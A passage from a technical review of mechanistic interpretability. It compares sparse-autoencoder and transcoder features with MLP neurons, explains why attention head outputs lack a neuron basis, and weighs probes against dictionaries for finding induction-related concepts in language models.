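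The drawback is that someone has to supply the guess. This is easy for literal induction, because the matching key is the token after an earlier copy of the current token, and any other key will do as the contrast. Neither paper tries these methods on repeated random tokens, so whether they explain an induction head as well as Farrell's single "I follow D" feature is untested. For "Aunt Sally", someone would have had to guess that the head looks for the name of an aunt or uncle, an idea Kamath and colleagues got from the features.

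### Features against neurons

A researcher can name what a head copies by reading the label of a feature, such as "'board' is next by induction". The main argument for using features instead of neurons was long that neurons are too muddled to label. That argument is now much weaker for MLP layers. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do, and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

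Shabalin and Piotrowski (*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, October 2026) also examined what transcoders learn that the neurons don't already provide. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both point in similar directions to those of a single neuron (cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7). In 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up about half or more of all feature activity in the later layers of most models. In the late layers of the Gemma models, they were only 6% to 37% of the features, a share that rose with model size, but they made up 58% to 83% of the activity.

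The neuron features also best matched the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the transcoder and the MLP layer each respond to small changes in their input. The full transcoder's agreement with the layer was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The neuron features alone reached the same figure, and the other features alone reached about 0.05. The neuron features also made up most of the features that reappeared in a second transcoder trained from another random seed, except in the widest dictionary, where they made up just under half.

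Keeping only the most active neurons and correcting the result with one trained linear map preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoders did, even though the transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately. Some of what the transcoders learn therefore improves the reconstruction without helping to preserve the predictions.

Neurons did clearly worse than transcoder features on narrow concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each one, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. In that text, the feature was active on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never. Neurons did better in a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, but still matched only 20.1% of the phrases. This comparison is the most relevant to induction features, because copying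 "board" is a similarly narrow event. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the model represents such phrases as units. There is better evidence for "board", since removing the feature mainly damaged predictions of "board".

Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, also from October 2026, makes the broader claim that most neurons never mixed unrelated roles. According to IBTimes UK, his audit of Qwen3-32B found that, besides the roughly 90% of neuron poles with one main role, about 7% have two related roles and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He explains the odd cases by proposing that a neuron starts with one pattern and branches out from it during training. One language neuron responds to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself". In an early image model, a neuron famous for responding to both cats and cars turns out to respond to pointed shapes, including fox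 faces and, according to Hindustan Times, pool tables.

A label this flexible may fit almost anything. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important but points out that the rise from 1.7% of neurons to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda adds that understanding some of what a neuron does doesn't guarantee understanding all of it, because the neuron may play another role in combination with others. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once, though it could still do several jobs at different times.

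### Attention layers have no neurons

These findings don't carry over to the outputs of attention heads in any direct way. In an MLP layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so the neurons are a fixed set of units that training can give meanings to. Nothing of the kind happens to the output of a head. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_O W_V = (W_O R^{-1})(R\, W_V),$$

so one could mix the 64 numbers of $\mathbf{z}_k$ with $R$, undo the mixing in $W_O$, and have exactly the same model. Suppose that a head's output is (3, 4). A rotation can turn it into (5, 0), and a matching change to $W_O$ leaves the residual stream as it was. The first number is 3 in one version and 5 in the other, so it makes no sense to ask what it stands for.

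An attention layer has heads instead of neurons, so the closest counterpart to a neuron feature is a feature that belongs almost entirely to one head, as "board" does to head 1.6. But a head is far too coarse a unit to identify what is being copied, because the same head copies "board", punctuation and variable names. Researchers therefore need another way to divide up its output. The singular vectors of the OV circuit are one candidate that doesn't change when $R$ does, but there are at most 64 of them to represent everything the head copies.

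Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer of Goodfire, makes a similar distinction. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he regards MLP layers as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects attention to need parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split up a model's weights. His view of attention is a forecast, but it suggests that even at Goodfire, where Cammarata works, people don't expect the good results for neurons to settle the question for attention.

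A feature's direction can at least be checked without relying on the texts that activate it. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* computes from the weights which tokens each residual-stream feature promotes, and labels a feature semantic if those tokens form a coherent group. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met this criterion. The researchers then removed such features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the text that activated each most. In each layer tested, this changed the logit of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched size. So when a feature promotes a clear set of tokens, its name seems trustworthy. Many of the remaining features may not promote any particular token. For example, a feature for "the previous token was A" acts by changing where a later head attends.

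### Known concepts and unknown ones

A probe is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on a model's activations to detect something a researcher has labelled. If SAE features were the model's real units, a few of them should make an excellent detector. Shabalin and Piotrowski recount that Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 yes-or-no tasks, and SAEs did not outperform ordinary logistic regression. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the comparison to eight transcoders, and plain neurons matched or beat the transcoder features in all eight cases.

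These scores measure detection, and a neuron can detect a concept well without being dedicated to it. On the two-word phrases, the best neurons reached a mean score of 0.988 out of 1, although their strongest activations were almost never on the target phrase. A neuron can be an excellent detector if it is slightly more active on the phrase than on most other text, but someone reading the texts that activate it most would learn nothing about the phrase.

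Detecting repeated text is a poor test for comparing dictionaries with simpler methods, because a short program can check whether the current token has occurred before and what followed it, without access to the model's activations. A probe trained to agree with such a program would not show whether the model uses what the probe detects.

Defenders of dictionaries reply that detecting known concepts was the wrong test, and that SAEs are better suited to discovering concepts nobody thought to label. Probes need labels, and contrastive covariances need a guess about which concept to look for. SAEs need neither, so a person reading through their features can find concepts they didn't expect.

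Work on induction offers a few relevant cases. Kissane and colleagues found the long-prefix head and the role of "and" in name copying by reading features, and a Lorsa head revealed head 5.7's role in copying "you".

These findings support the defenders of dictionaries, but they are few and include only the successes. Most of the other guesses about GPT-2 Small's heads remain untested. Nobody has checked what people would notice about the same heads if they worked from singular vectors, or from a list of the texts where each head attends most strongly. The "and" signal is the strongest case, because earlier head-by-head work on that circuit had missed it. Long-prefix induction is a weaker case, because researchers had already found it elsewhere without a dictionary.
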